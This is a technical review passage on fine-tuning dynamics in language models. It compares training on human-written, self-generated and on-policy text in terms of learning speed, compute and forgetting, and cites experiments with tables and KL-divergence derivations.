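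These figures are surprisals, which describe single texts, so they aren't comparable with the filter's 1.39 nats, which is a divergence between two distributions. The mean surprisal of texts from one source, which is the SFT loss, equals the source's KL divergence from the model plus the source's entropy, a measure of how varied its texts are. Suppose a model is right a quarter of the time and its correct answers have a mean surprisal of 24 nats. The filter accounts for 1.39 of these, and the other 22.6 are entropy, because the model can write a correct answer in many ways. Unfiltered samples can also have a mean surprisal of 24 nats, although their divergence from the model is zero. A human answer's surprisal of 252 nats is therefore not the divergence of human writing from the model. Calculating that divergence would require the probability with which people write each possible answer.

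In most comparisons, models are more accurate after fine-tuning on text with low surprisal, even though it produces smaller gradients. This may be partly because training on one response also changes the probabilities of others, so the size of an update is a poor measure of its usefulness.

### How one update affects other responses

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse these side effects step by step. (Yi Ren is not the first author of the 2024 comparison of human and GPT-4 answers.) *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their central formula. If a model takes one training step on prompt $x$ with target $y$, its log-probabilities for another prompt $x'$ change by approximately

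$$\Delta \ln p(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

- $G$ is the gradient derived earlier, the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target. It determines the size and direction of the push.
- $K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly the logits for the two prompts depend on the same weights. If $K$ is close to zero, training on $x$ hardly affects $x'$.
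- $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average change, because the probabilities must still add up to one.

The approximation leaves out terms proportional to $\eta^2$ and describes the prediction of a single token. Analyzing a full response is more complicated because each token depends on the ones before it.

In the formula, an unusual phrase in one answer produces a large $G$, which affects the answers to every prompt for which $K$ is large, and these can include unrelated answers. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* suggests that this may be why some kinds of hallucination become more common after fine-tuning. The model may reuse phrases or facts from the answer to one question when it answers another.

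Under the formula, small gradients can also add up. If many examples push the model towards the same useful habit, such as writing out an intermediate result, their effects on its answer to a new question reinforce each other. Pushes towards one author's accidental wording are less likely to help. This would explain how text with small gradients could improve accuracy faster, but it is an inference from the formula, and Ren and Sutherland did not measure it.

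Ren and Sutherland also apply the analysis to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response and lowers that of a rejected one. Suppose the rejected token is the 1 percent token from the earlier example. Lowering its probability reverses the signs of the training step, so its log-probability falls by $1.80\eta$. The log-probability of the 9 percent token also falls, by $0.72\eta$, and only the 90 percent token gains. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why running DPO for too long on off-policy data can make even the preferred responses less likely. If the rejected token is instead the 90 percent token, lowering its probability raises both of the others. In on-policy DPO, the current model generates the rejected responses, so it more often gives them a high probability.

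### Four meanings of "faster"

A claim that a model learns faster can refer to any of four measurements.

- Steps to a given accuracy: the model reaches the same score after fewer updates to its weights.
- Examples needed: the model reaches the same score with fewer prompts or fewer target responses.
- Accuracy at a fixed budget: the model scores higher after the same number of steps or examples.
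- Total compute: the whole procedure requires less computation, including the work of generating, checking and scoring the responses.

Whether a method is faster depends on what is measured. For example, sampling new responses at every step may reduce the number of steps but increase total computation, because the responses have to be generated. The comparisons of human-written and model-written answers in mathematics measured accuracy at a fixed budget.

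### Steps to a given accuracy

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, recorded which training examples a model had learned after each pass through the data. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on 6,142 short factual questions, such as where a person was born or where a company was founded. Before training, they had the model answer each question 170 times. Ten were the model's most probable answers, each after a different set of worked examples, and the other 160 were random samples. If no answer was correct, they classed the fact as unknown.

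When half of the training facts were unknown, the model learned those much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it reproduced most of the known answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it reproduced all of them.

An answer the model doesn't know starts with a low probability, so its early gradients are larger than those of a known answer. But the model needs more steps to learn it, because the correct answer has to become more probable than every competing answer, and learning one person's birthplace doesn't help with another's. The size of a single update is therefore a poor guide to how many updates a model needs. *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, by Zhang and Wu (2024), also reports that models learn facts slowly in fine-tuning and that learning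 them takes up considerable model capacity.

Slow learning was an advantage in this case because, after the peak, the model's accuracy on new questions fell as it learned the remaining unknown facts. In a linear fit by Gekhman and colleagues, learning a full dataset of known facts added 7.3 points to accuracy, while learning one of unknown facts subtracted 8.3. Removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference when training stopped at the peak, but it prevented most of the decline when training continued for 50 passes.

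These results come from one model and concern unfamiliar facts, not unfamiliar wording. A human-written solution to a mathematics problem can have improbable wording and still use only methods the model can already use. The experiment doesn't show that a model would learn as slowly from such a solution.

More recent learning curves differ between skills and facts. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and is then trained to bring its probabilities for each token of that response closer to a teacher model's. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tracked four student models through three passes over 20,000 synthetic prompts. The share of exactly correct student responses rose from near zero to above 95 percent when the teacher had a new skill, but never rose much above 30 percent when the teacher had new facts. The remaining errors were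 concentrated at positions that depended on a missing fact, where the teacher gave the right digits high probability and the student spread its probability across several candidates.

Training on a model's own current samples can reduce the number of steps needed, but the benefit depends on the goal. Tajwar and colleagues first studied this with an artificial task in which a response is ten tokens chosen from a hundred. In one version, the highest reward went to tokens that the starting model rarely produced, and in the other to tokens that it produced often. They varied how many samples the model generated before training on them. With large batches, later updates used samples from an older version of the model, which slowed learning considerably when the rewarded tokens were rare and much less when they were common.

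Tajwar and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. In one task the reward went to short answers, which the starting model seldom wrote. With PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the reward rose faster when the model generated 64 or 128 samples at a time than when it generated 192 or 256. In another task the reward went to answers of average length, which the starting model already wrote, and the number of samples generated at a time hardly mattered. New samples therefore help most when good responses are far from what the model initially writes, because the samples shift along with the model. Every sample in these experiments came from the model at some stage, so they test the effect of how recent the samples are, not of whether the model wrote them.

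Thinking Machines report a much larger reduction in steps, but it has a different cause. They trained Qwen3 8B Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, in fewer than 10 steps. Both methods trained the model on its own responses, but reinforcement learning gave one reward for a whole response, whereas the teacher gave feedback on every token. The teacher had also already found a good strategy. These two differences can explain the faster learning without any effect of authorship.

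None of these experiments compares how many steps a model needs to reach the same accuracy when trained on its own answers and when trained on human answers to the same questions.

### Examples needed

The number of examples depends on whether you count prompts or responses. Thinking Machines repeated their mathematics experiment with a single problem. The student trained for 20 steps on 256 of its own responses per step, or 5,120 in total, each with feedback from the teacher. It roughly matched the teacher on AIME.

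Training on each response more than once can also save data. In the short-answer task of Tajwar and colleagues, one method trained on the best of several samples. With a fixed number of samples, it did better with two updates per sample than with one. Many more updates made the results worse, because the model was then copying old samples instead of finding better ones.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* that on-policy distillation often outperforms training on teacher-written responses while using substantially less data. The reduction is in stored data, since the student has to generate new responses throughout training.

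Kang (2025), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, used data more efficiently by choosing different questions. The method measures how often a model answers a training question correctly before it has memorised the solution in the training data, and prioritises questions on which this accuracy is low. This was 1.5 to 2 times as data-efficient as adding examples at random. The result is compatible with the finding that more probable answers train a model better, because even when a question is difficult for a model, one correct solution can be more probable than another. A developer could therefore choose difficult questions and then the most probable correct answers to them.

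### Accuracy at a fixed budget

Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on datasets of equal size that differed in how well the original model knew the facts. A fact was highly known if the model's most probable answer was correct after every set of worked examples, maybe known if that answer was correct after only some sets, and weakly known if that answer was never correct but randomly sampled answers sometimes were. The table shows accuracy on new questions of all kinds.

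| Facts used for training | Accuracy at the best stopping point (%) | Accuracy after 50 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 |

Training on maybe-known facts produced higher accuracy than training on highly known facts. Both models scored about 98 percent on new questions about highly known facts, but on questions about maybe-known facts, the model trained on maybe-known facts scored 69.9 percent and the other scored 60.1. This fits the gradient calculation for targets with a probability close to 1, which leave almost nothing to learn. But at the low end of the range, the unknown facts had the largest initial gradients and gave the worst results.

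The most controlled comparison of student-written and teacher-written responses found almost no difference in accuracy. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, distilled Llama 3.1 8B teachers into Llama 3.2 1B students for 150 steps. The tasks were medical questions, scientific questions and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Either the student or the teacher wrote the responses, and either way the student received the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The best average accuracy across the three tasks was 72 percent with student-written responses and 73 percent with teacher-written ones.

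The direction of the KL divergence mattered more than the author. With forward KL, accuracy stayed between 71 and 73 percent for both authors and both learning rates. With reverse KL it ranged from 35 to 72 percent. Piskorz and colleagues explain the difference with the two gradients. For forward KL the gradient is $p_j - t_j$, where $p$ is the student's distribution and $t$ the teacher's. For reverse KL it is

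$$p_j\left[\ln\frac{p_j}{t_j} - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, t)\right]$$

The factor $p_j$ makes this gradient small for any token that the student rarely produces, even if the teacher gives it a high probability. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and the teacher gives them 1, 9 and 90 percent. For the third token, the forward gradient is −0.89 and the reverse gradient is only −0.085. Such disagreements are common in the contexts that teacher-written responses create for the student, so these responses suit forward KL better than reverse KL.

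The forward-KL result is relevant to ordinary fine-tuning because SFT can be derived from forward-KL distillation. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) does this by replacing the teacher's full distribution with the single token the teacher sampled. But that replacement loses information, and each student in the experiment came from the same model family as its teacher. Human answers are less likely to resemble the student's own text than answers from a larger Llama model are. Student-written responses had one advantage, higher accuracy on harder versions of Countdown, but it did not reliably persist after further reinforcement learning.

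Accuracy can also rise quickly when a model mainly becomes more reliable on problems that it could already solve sometimes. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports this pattern in small students trained by on-policy distillation, which attempted each problem 32 or 48 times before and after training. Distillation raised the share of problems that the students solved in one attempt, but never above the share that they had solved at least once in all their attempts before training. The number of problems solved at least once barely changed, and problems that the students had never solved before supplied at most an eighth of the improvement. A correctness filter has a stricter limit, because a question that the model never answers correctly contributes no training data.

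A model that is ahead at one training budget may not stay ahead. In *Regurgitative Training*, a small translation model trained on human translations eventually overtook a copy trained on model-generated ones.

### Total compute

Self-generated answers take time to produce. Wu and colleagues needed many hours of computing to generate theirs, which could easily be more than the time saved by training for a few hundred fewer steps.

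Thinking Machines estimated the total compute for a model learning competition mathematics. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Qwen3 8B Base on 400,000 prompts with responses from a stronger model, reaching 60 percent on the 2024 AIME problems. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 percent in about 150 steps, using 77,000 prompts. They estimated that continuing with SFT instead would have taken about 2 million prompts in total to reach 70 percent.

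Distillation needed about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations for student and teacher together. The additional SFT would have needed $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ for training alone, about 9 times as many, or $4.9 \times 10^{21}$ including generation of the teacher's responses, about 30 times as many. These estimates leave out the initial training on 400,000 prompts, which both routes require. Including that training and the generation of its responses brings the totals to about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ for distillation and $6.1 \times 10^{21}$ for SFT, which reduces the ratio from 30 to about 4.

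The SFT figure is an extrapolation, and Thinking Machines note that it assumes steady improvement. A 10-point gain on a test of 30 problems is three problems. The two methods also differ in feedback, not only in who wrote the text. Distillation used the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, whereas SFT used only the tokens that another model had sampled. When Piskorz and colleagues gave the same feedback on the student's responses and another model's, the advantage in accuracy disappeared, though they used smaller models and easier tasks. The Qwen developers report that on-policy distillation took a tenth of the processor time of reinforcement learning and reached a higher AIME score, 74.4 against 67.6 percent. Both methods use the student's own samples, so this comparison again reflects the kind of feedback.

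In small-scale experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, whether on-policy DPO was faster than DPO on a fixed dataset depended on the task. When the goal was to write short answers, on-policy DPO reached the target in 0.4 hours and DPO on the fixed dataset took 1.3 hours. In a harder version with skewed data, DPO on the fixed dataset took only 0.12 hours but levelled off at an average length of 11.8, while on-policy DPO took 0.4 hours and reached zero. PPO and another method that trained on current samples took 4.8 to 15.5 hours on these two tasks.

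The student's samples don't always have to come from its current version. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, had each student generate its responses once, before training, and then used the teacher's feedback on that fixed set. This method led to higher accuracy than sampling from the current student in 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs, whose models had between 1.5 and 235 billion parameters. It also made training up to 11.4 times faster. The gains in accuracy were larger when the teacher and student had less in common. In such pairs, the student's responses become less typical of the teacher as they get longer, which makes the teacher's feedback less useful.

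## Forgetting after training on likely text and on on-policy text

In Ren and colleagues' experiments, training on human-written answers usually damaged abilities outside the training task more than training on GPT-4's answers did. Researchers have since offered two explanations for this kind of difference. Wu and colleagues attribute forgetting to unlikely tokens. If they are right, any text that is likely under the model should be safe to train on, regardless of who wrote it or when. Chen and colleagues instead attribute reduced forgetting to on-policy data, the responses that a model samples as it trains. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives the same explanation.

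The explanations disagree most clearly about answers that a model writes once, before training. These answers are very likely under the model, but they stop being on-policy after the first update.

### Unlikely tokens

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B with LoRA on either MBPP or MATH, then tested each model on the other task and on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and BIRD (database queries). Under Llama 3, average perplexity was 4.83 for the human-written MBPP answers, 1.69 for the self-rephrased ones and 1.16 for the self-generated ones. The human-written MATH answers averaged only 2.45, much closer to the model's own text.

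A fourth set of runs used the human answers but masked their least likely tokens. The model first computes the perplexity of every token in a single pass. The training loss then leaves out tokens with perplexity above a threshold, usually 2.5, which excludes 20 to 24 percent of all tokens. The model still reads the masked tokens as context but does not learn to produce them.

Each cell in the table gives the average change on the other four tasks, then the change on the trained task, both as percentages of the model's starting accuracy.

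| Model and trained task | Human answers | Self-rephrased | Self-generated | Human answers, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −34.7 / −2.2 | −5.3 / −9.6 | +3.1 / +1.6 | −0.2 / +3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −14.1 / −17.8 | −1.1 / +4.8 | +0.3 / +9.6 | −0.3 / +6.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −38.2 / −21.8 | −3.2 / −4.7 | −8.1 / +5.7 | +0.4 / 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −36.7 / −22.8 | −14.1 / −28.8 | −1.7 / +9.1 | −2.9 / +7.8 |

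All three alternatives to the plain human answers reduced forgetting in every row. The masked answers are the most informative because they keep the human author's method and wording and change only which tokens count towards the loss. For the MBPP answers, Llama 3 took 4.5 minutes of computing to find the unlikely tokens, much less than it took to rephrase the answers or generate its own.

Rephrasing reduced forgetting on the other tasks but often hurt accuracy on the trained task. Llama's accuracy on MBPP and Gemma's accuracy on MATH both fell further after training on rephrased answers than after training on the human originals. Wu and colleagues removed rewrites with a wrong final answer but did not check the reasoning, so errors in the reasoning may have caused these larger drops.

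Training on a model's own wrong answers can still preserve its other abilities. When Llama 3 trained only on its own incorrect MBPP programs, it scored 77.0 percent on GSM8K and 80.2 percent on ARC, up from 72.6 and 78.2 before training. Its MBPP score was 56.1 percent, compared with 60.6 percent after training only on correct programs. Correctness therefore affected the trained task, while the other tasks benefited from predictable text whether it was right or wrong.

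If unlikely tokens cause the damage, masking other tokens should not help. This held for Llama trained on MBPP, whose performance on the other tasks fell by 40.4 percent when a random quarter of the tokens was masked and by 33.0 percent when the most likely quarter was masked. For Gemma, however, random masking reduced the drop from 38.2 to 8.6 percent, even though the model was still training on about three quarters of the unlikely tokens. Something else must have contributed to Gemma's forgetting.

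A small number of extremely unlikely tokens may cause much of the forgetting. In the human MBPP answers, about 6 percent of tokens had a perplexity above 1,000 under Gemma, which means a probability below 0.1 percent. Masking only these tokens during training cut the performance loss on other tasks from 38.2 to 2.9 percent. Similarly, training Llama on every token of the human MATH answers lowered its average score on GSM8K and ARC from 75 to 58 percent. When the 1.7 percent of tokens with a perplexity above 1,000 were masked, the average after training was 70 percent, and when 11 percent of tokens were masked, it was 77 percent.

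### How much these models learned

The models in these experiments learned little from any of the answers. Llama's 3.2 percent gain on MBPP after training on masked answers amounts to seven more problems solved out of 378. Gemma solved the same number of MBPP problems before and after this training. The gains on MATH were larger, but at most about three percentage points. A model that has hardly learned anything can easily keep its other abilities, so the experiments are stronger evidence that training on predictable text avoids damage than that a model can learn a lot from such text without forgetting.

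The learning rate also affects the comparison. Most runs used a rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. When Wu and colleagues reduced it to $10^{-7}$, Llama lost only 1.6 percent on the other tasks after training on the unmasked human MBPP answers, instead of 34.7 percent, and its MBPP accuracy rose by 1.3 percent instead of falling. Training on masked answers still gave slightly better results at the lower rate, with gains of 1.4 percent on the other tasks and 2.2 percent on MBPP. Most of the difference at the higher rate therefore arose because that rate suited predictable text but was far too high for the human answers.

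DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, also reduced forgetting. After Llama was trained with DoRA on human MBPP answers, its performance on other tasks fell by 1.9 percent, but its MBPP accuracy fell by 8.0 percent.

Wu and colleagues suggest that predictable text preserves abilities because it changes the weights less. In Llama, the size of the weight change was 17.8 after training on human MBPP answers, 7.3 after rephrased ones, 6.5 after self-generated ones and 0.55 after masked ones. The explanation fails for Gemma, whose weights changed by almost the same amount after training on rephrased answers (5.8) and human answers (5.7). Its performance on other tasks fell by 3.2 percent after the rephrased answers and 38.2 percent after the human ones.

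They also limited the weight change in Llama by using dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. With unmasked human answers and weight changes between 0.54 and 0.75, Llama lost between 3.5 and 11.2 percent on other tasks, much less than 34.7 percent but still more than with masking. Forgetting therefore depends partly on the size of the weight change and partly on which tokens cause it.

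### Exceptions and answer formats

The raw scores for a third model, Mistral 7B, contradict the general pattern. After training on human MBPP answers, its scores on the other four tasks rose by an average of about 5 percent of their starting values. After training on its own answers, they fell by about 1 percent. Both averages combine large changes in both directions. For example, after Mistral trained on its own answers, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 31.7 to 22.5 percent, while its accuracy on MATH rose from 17.2 to 19.0 percent.

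Some apparent forgetting may be a change in answer format. After training on human MATH answers, Mistral scored exactly zero on GSM8K. The scoring script accepted only a number written after four hash signs, while the MATH prompts asked for a final line starting with "Answer:". A model that had learned the MATH format would score zero even if it solved every problem. GSM8K also accounts for much of Llama's loss after training on human MBPP answers. Its GSM8K score fell from 72.6 to 18.5 percent, a relative loss of 75 percent, compared with 14 to 26 percent on the other three tasks. Training on programs without explanations may have made the model less likely to explain its reasoning or to follow the required answer format.

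Gemma's 8.1 percent loss after training on its own MBPP answers also looks unreliable. It depends partly on an ARC score of 58.45 percent, which is identical to the original model's GSM8K score and may be a copying error.

### Divergence from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that predicts forgetting under any training method. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and favours the higher-scoring ones. The SFT data included mathematics solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and chemistry answers from GPT-4o, so these experiments don't test human-written text.

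For each method, they trained dozens of models with different learning rates and other settings, then compared the best combinations of new-task performance and retained abilities, so that no method was judged at a learning rate that suited another. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with GRPO retained more of their accuracy on six general benchmarks than models trained with SFT. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with large losses elsewhere.

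To run many more experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image classifier. They first trained it to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one and to recognise items of clothing. They then trained it on the digit task alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. A picture of a 4 has five correct labels (0, 2, 4, 6 and 8), so many output distributions solve the digit task perfectly. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label. One version of SFT used the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, and another used two labels for each parity.

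Suppose a classifier initially gives each even label a probability of 16 percent and each odd label 4 percent for a picture of a 4. Removing the odd labels, which are wrong, and rescaling the rest gives each even label 20 percent. The KL divergence of this target from the classifier is $\ln(1/0.8)$, or 0.22 nats. A target that puts all the probability on 0 is just as accurate, but its divergence is $\ln(1/0.16)$, or 1.83 nats, because it also removes four correct labels.

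Across about 500 training runs and checkpoints for each method, a single curve described the relation between forgetting and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the trained one. The divergence was measured only on the new task. A quadratic fit accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). Reverse KL divergence did nearly as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93, while measures of weight change reached only 0.34 to 0.58 and measures of change in activations 0.52 to 0.55. For language models, the $R^2$ for KL divergence was 0.71.

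Shenfeld and colleagues then used SFT to train the classifier on labels chosen to be perfectly accurate while diverging as little as possible from the original model, and it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. They also fine-tuned a model on responses from a second model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and the first retained as much as the second. Chen and colleagues found only slightly more forgetting when they ran SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run. The models in these SFT experiments did not sample their training data as they learned, so a fixed dataset can also lead to a solution close to the original model, as on-policy sampling can.

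The lowest-divergence labels follow the original classifier's distribution with the wrong answers removed. Self-generated answers have the same distribution when they are sampled at temperature 1 and filtered for correctness. Training on this distribution was the best method for the classifier, but Chen and colleagues found that training language models on answers collected in nearly the same way could cause severe forgetting.

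### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues trained models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. For SFT, they used answers from Llama 3.3 70B, keeping only the correct ones. They compared SFT with GRPO and REINFORCE, an older algorithm that weights each sampled response by its own reward. If correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, REINFORCE amounts to SFT on the current model's own correct answers, apart from any penalty for moving away from the initial model.

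In each cell of the table, the first figure is the gain on the trained task and the second is the average fall on the other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative fall is an improvement.

| Model and method | Countdown | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 25.5 / 36.4 | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 7.5 / −0.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 60.4 / −0.5 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
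| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 10.4 / 29.2 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 11.9 / −0.1 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 29.2 / −0.3 | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 |

On Countdown, GRPO raised Llama's accuracy by 60.4 points without lowering its average on the other tasks, while SFT raised accuracy by 25.5 points and lowered that average by 36.4. GRPO's low forgetting here therefore cannot be a by-product of learning little. SFT on Countdown also reduced the same model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, from 41.6 percent to zero, while the win rate after reinforcement learning was 42.0 percent.

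When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the initial model, the balance between learning and forgetting barely changed, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. Developers often credit this penalty with protecting old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues also used no such penalty in their GRPO runs.

### Old samples and new samples

The decisive comparison is SFT on the initial model's own correct answers. Chen and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from that model and kept every correct one. The table gives the average drop on other tasks in percentage points, with the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ measured on the trained task in brackets.

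| Model and training method | Countdown | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT on its own answers | 25.3 (796.7) | 6.9 (52.4) | 34.6 (39.3) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT on the 70B model's answers | 24.2 (1,254.7) | 26.2 (61.1) | 28.9 (48.4) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GRPO | −0.6 (70.6) | 1.6 (2.6) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SFT on its own answers | 19.5 (896.1) | 3.0 (25.0) | 14.0 (3.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SFT on the 70B model's answers | 29.5 (846.6) | 6.2 (47.8) | 11.9 (9.2) |
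| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GRPO | 0.9 (34.9) | 0.6 (1.5) | 0.5 (0.4) |

Training a model on its own answers caused less forgetting than training it on the larger model's answers in three of six cases and more in the other three. GRPO caused the least forgetting in every case. Training a model on text it had written was therefore not enough to protect its other abilities.

Renewing the samples made a large difference. In another set of runs, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts and trained on the correct ones, until they matched the accuracy of SFT on the 70B model's answers. On both IFEval and MMLU, they reached that accuracy with little or no forgetting. Ordinary SFT on approximately on-policy data was therefore enough, without an RL algorithm. The data was only approximately on-policy because each round's answers went slightly out of date as the model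 trained on them.

This result doesn't rule out the likelihood explanation, because new samples are also likely under the current model. But after a model has trained on its old answers once, they should be even more likely under it. If low perplexity under the current model were enough to prevent forgetting, repeating these answers should be safe. Measuring the perplexity of the training data during these runs would test this directly, but Chen and colleagues didn't report it.

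The problem may be that SFT uses a finite set of samples. SFT on the initial model's correct answers and RL with a correctness reward have nearly the same target distribution, yet for Llama 3.2 1B on IFEval, SFT ended at a divergence of 52.4 and RL at 2.6. The classifier had only ten possible labels, so samples could represent its distribution well. A language model's correct answers can have millions of wordings, and five samples per prompt cover very few of them. Training repeatedly on those few makes the model favour their phrasing over other correct answers, which moves it away from its original distribution. RL draws new samples each round, so it doesn't keep reinforcing the same phrases. Nobody has isolated this effect, but it would also explain why Thinking Machines saw a model get worse when it trained on its own unfiltered samples.

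### Why self-generated answers protected one set of models

Wu and colleagues found almost no forgetting when Llama 3 trained on its own answers, while Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting with other Llama and Qwen models. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

- Out of 32 answers per question, Wu and colleagues kept the correct one with the lowest perplexity. Chen and colleagues drew five and kept all the correct ones. The first dataset was therefore more predictable than an ordinary sample from the same model.
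- For MBPP, Llama 3 produced a correct answer to only 213 of the 374 training questions. Chen and colleagues started with 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, with up to five answers for each, so their models could go through far more updates.
- Wu and colleagues used LoRA and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Chen and colleagues don't mention LoRA. They used a rate of $10^{-4}$ for models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the larger ones.
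- Llama's accuracy rose by at most three points in the first set of experiments. In the second, models often gained 10 points or more, which gave them more opportunity to forget.

The evidence is most direct for the learning rate, because both groups tested it. When Chen and colleagues reduced the rate for SFT on self-generated answers from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$, the models forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy on the trained task, even after ten passes instead of two. The two groups' results are therefore compatible. Light training on a fixed set of predictable answers causes little forgetting, but a model may not be able to improve much on such a set without forgetting. LoRA is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Gemma forgot a great deal when trained on human answers with or without LoRA. However, neither group trained the same model on its own answers both with and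 without LoRA.

### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Chen and colleagues also tested the rule that Shenfeld and colleagues proposed, and found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their own models, methods and tasks. The square of that coefficient is about 0.27, so a straight line would account for about 27 percent of the variation, compared with 71 percent for the curve that Shenfeld and colleagues fitted to their language models.

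The relationship between divergence and forgetting is weak partly because the comparison mixes different tasks. Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost 14 points at a divergence of 3.0 when it trained on its own MMLU answers, but less than one point at a divergence of 34.9 when it learned Countdown with GRPO. Divergences on Countdown were much larger for every method. The relationship might hold within each task even if no single curve fits all of them.

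The rule also fails for some comparisons within a task. In every column of the table above, GRPO has both the lowest KL divergence and the least forgetting. But when the two sources of SFT answers are compared, the one with the higher divergence caused less forgetting in four of the six cases. Chen and colleagues estimated KL divergence from only 100 examples, so measurement error may explain some of the close cases.

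Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism behind the rule. They measure the divergence on the new task, and it is not obvious why a large change in a model's answers to chemistry questions should damage its ability to write programs. One hint is that, in the image classifier, training steps that changed the KL divergence more also tended to move the weights in a direction that increased the error on clothing.

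### Forward and reverse KL with two peaks

Results show more forgetting after SFT than after reinforcement learning, although the usual account of their objectives predicts the opposite. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, which penalises a model for giving low probability to anything in the target distribution, so the model tends to spread probability widely. Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL divergence, which allows a model to concentrate on one part of the target and ignore the rest. Chen and colleagues used a simple simulation to explain why the results contradict the prediction.

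In the simulation, a response is a single number. The target distribution has two peaks, each a normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma)$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. One represents existing knowledge and the other the new task:

$$\pi^* = 0.75\,\mathcal{N}(-3.0,\,1.0) + 0.25\,\mathcal{N}(3.5,\,0.7)$$

Learning was measured by the model's overlap with the new peak and forgetting by its loss of overlap with the old one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first version, the model was a single normal distribution near the old peak, so it had to move away from that peak to increase its overlap with the new one by 0.9. It lost 0.64 of its old overlap with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL, so the usual account was correct in this case.

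In the second version, the model had two peaks from the start:

$$\pi = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(-3.5,\,1.0) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{N}(0.5,\,0.7), \qquad \alpha = 0.75$$

The second peak represents some initial ability on the new task, although it is in the wrong place. Reverse KL moved this peak to the target and left the old one almost intact. Forward KL reached the same overlap with the new peak but lost 0.12 of the old.

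The loss function shows why. Call the model's two peaks $q_{\text{old}}$ and $q_{\text{new}}$. In the forward-KL runs, the training samples $y$ come only from the new task's peak. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight of the old peak is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\bigl[-\ln \pi(y)\bigr] = \frac{q_{\text{new}}(y) - q_{\text{old}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

For a sample near 3.5, $q_{\text{old}}$ is negligible and the derivative is about $1/(1-\alpha)$, or 4. Because the derivative is positive, gradient descent on every such sample reduces $\alpha$, which takes probability away from existing knowledge. Under reverse KL, the model generates the samples itself. Samples from its old peak already roughly match the target, so they change the model little.

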